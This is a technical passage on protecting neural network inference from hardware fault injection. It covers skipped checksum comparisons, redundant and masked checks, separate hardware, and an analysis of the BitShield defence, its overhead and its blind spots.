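### One branch decides

Clipping, checksums and voting all end with a step in which the processor compares two values and, depending on the result, changes a number, raises an alarm or carries on. If a fault makes the processor skip that step, the program behaves as if the check had passed.

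Suppose a checksum misses one wrong product in a billion, and an attacker hits an intended instruction in 13% of attempts, the rate Hommes and colleagues measured in one experiment. If the hits are independent, the attacker both corrupts the product and skips the comparison in 1.7% of attempts. A stronger checksum would not lower this figure, because the comparison never runs in those attempts.

Persistent faults make the attack easier, because the attacker can disable the check first and corrupt the model later. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flipped bit makes a function return before its checksum comparison. A disabled check raises no alarm, just like a check that finds nothing wrong. A program can tell the two apart by occasionally giving the check a deliberately wrong sum and confirming that the alarm goes off. The threshold and the variable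 that records the alarm need the same protection as stored checksums.

### Repeating the comparison in different forms

The simplest remedy is to compare more than once. The program can test whether the residual is below the threshold, do other work, and then repeat the test on bit-inverted copies. It can also store the verdict as one of two 32-bit patterns that differ in every bit, with "failed" as the initial value. A single flipped bit then produces neither pattern, and the program treats anything except the exact "passed" pattern as a failure.

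With two comparisons, the attacker in the example needs three hits, which succeed together in 0.2% of attempts, again assuming the hits are independent. One long glitch may skip two neighbouring instructions, so the comparisons should be far apart. The developer also has to inspect the compiled program, because an optimizing compiler may delete the second comparison as redundant.

Repeating a comparison adds a few instructions per check, far fewer than a matrix product takes. The evidence for repeating it comes from cryptography. Erata and colleagues cite two groups that proposed redundant instructions for microcontrollers on which a fault makes the processor skip an instruction. This redundancy may not cover faults that replace one instruction with another. None of the neural network studies discussed here measures how much repeated comparisons help, so the 0.2% is only an illustration.

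### Making the answer depend on the check

A program can also avoid the branch by making the answer unusable until the check has run. For each output score, it draws two secret random numbers, m and r, and adds m to the score. After the checksum calculation, it subtracts

m + r × (observed sum − predicted sum)

With a score of 22, m = 50 and r = 7, the program first stores 72. If the sums agree, it subtracts 50 and recovers 22. If a fault has raised the score and the observed sum by 8, the program subtracts 50 + 7 × 8 = 106 from 80 and gets −26. If a fault skips the subtraction, the score stays at 72. Each score needs its own random numbers, because shifting all the scores equally would not change which one is highest.

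This takes a few operations and two random numbers per score. It suits integer networks, because floating-point rounding would also disturb correct answers. The method turns a wrong answer chosen by the attacker into a random one, so the receiver still has to recognize a damaged result, for example by checking a known constant that passes through the same steps. It doesn't protect the score after the subtraction. This is a sketch of the principle, without measurements on a neural network. BitShield, described below, applies a related idea to its own detector.

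### Moving the check to other hardware

If a second processor makes the comparison, the attacker has to disturb both processors. Slalom runs its checks in an enclave, which protects them from other software but not necessarily from a fault-injection probe held over the chip. A separate chip or a remote server gives better physical separation, but adds cost and delay. If the two chips share a power supply, one voltage glitch may still disrupt both.

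*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that many microcontrollers used for machine learning have no trusted execution environment, the general term for protected areas such as enclaves. Its three example boards have between 340 KB and 1 MB of memory, which leaves little room for a second copy of the model or an elaborate defence. Slalom's experiments measure the overhead of checking in an enclave on a server, but they include no injected faults, so they don't show how well the separation holds against a physical attacker.

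### Checking the code with BitShield

BitShield is a defence for compiled networks that checks both the code and the network's behaviour. The compiler adds it without retraining the network.

Before every layer, the program computes a checksum of its own code and stops if it is wrong. This detects most bit flips in the code early, but an attacker can disable the comparison, so a second detector runs alongside the network. It measures how strongly the last layer would have to change to turn the answer into a uniform guess. To do this, the program computes the gradient of the distance between the network's probabilities and equal probabilities, then sums the absolute values of its entries. During preparation, it records the range of this sum on the training data and widens it somewhat. A sum outside that range indicates a fault.

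The code checksum also serves as a key for this detector. The program scrambles some of the detector's numbers by XORing them with the correct checksum, then XORs the results with the checksum it has just computed. If the two checksums match, the second XOR restores the original numbers. For example, XORing 0101 with the correct checksum 0011 gives 0110, and XORing that with 0011 restores 0101. If a flipped bit in the code changes the checksum to 1011, the result is 1101, and the wrong number should push the total out of range. The compiler spreads the scrambling over many instructions, so an attacker can't remove it with one flip.

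Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested ten compiled classifiers in simulations based on real Rowhammer measurements. The attackers knew the defence, and an attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without causing an alarm or a crash.

| Attack | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
|---|---|---|
| Code, most damaging flips | 100% | 0% |
| Code, least noticeable flips | 100% | 0% |
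| Weights | 96.24% | 7.48% |

Running time rose by 2.47% on average and 8.22% at most. These are the best results for any defence against code faults discussed here, but the zeros depend partly on the simulated memory, because the attacker found no usable bits to flip in 2,346 of the 5,000 attempts on code. An attacker using a laser would not face the same limits. Attacks on weights succeeded more often, 15.29% of the time, when the attacker avoided more of the weights that affect the detector.

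The detector has a blind spot that follows from its formula. If the last layer is a weighted sum followed by softmax, the total is

Σ|yᵢ − 1/J| × Σ|hⱼ|

where the yᵢ are the probabilities, J is the number of classes and the hⱼ are the layer's inputs. The first factor measures how confident the network is, regardless of which class it favours. With two classes, the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both give 0.8. A fault that only swaps two classes at the output would therefore leave the total unchanged.

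Chen, Yuan and colleagues leave it to the user to test whether the total lies within the range, so this final comparison also needs one of the remedies above.

BitShield is also designed only for flips that persist in memory. The softmax glitch leaves the stored code intact, so the code checksum stays correct. The glitched output puts all the probability on one class. For ten classes, this gives a first factor of 1.8, almost the same as for a normal, confident answer. If the detector uses this formula, it probably wouldn't raise an alarm.
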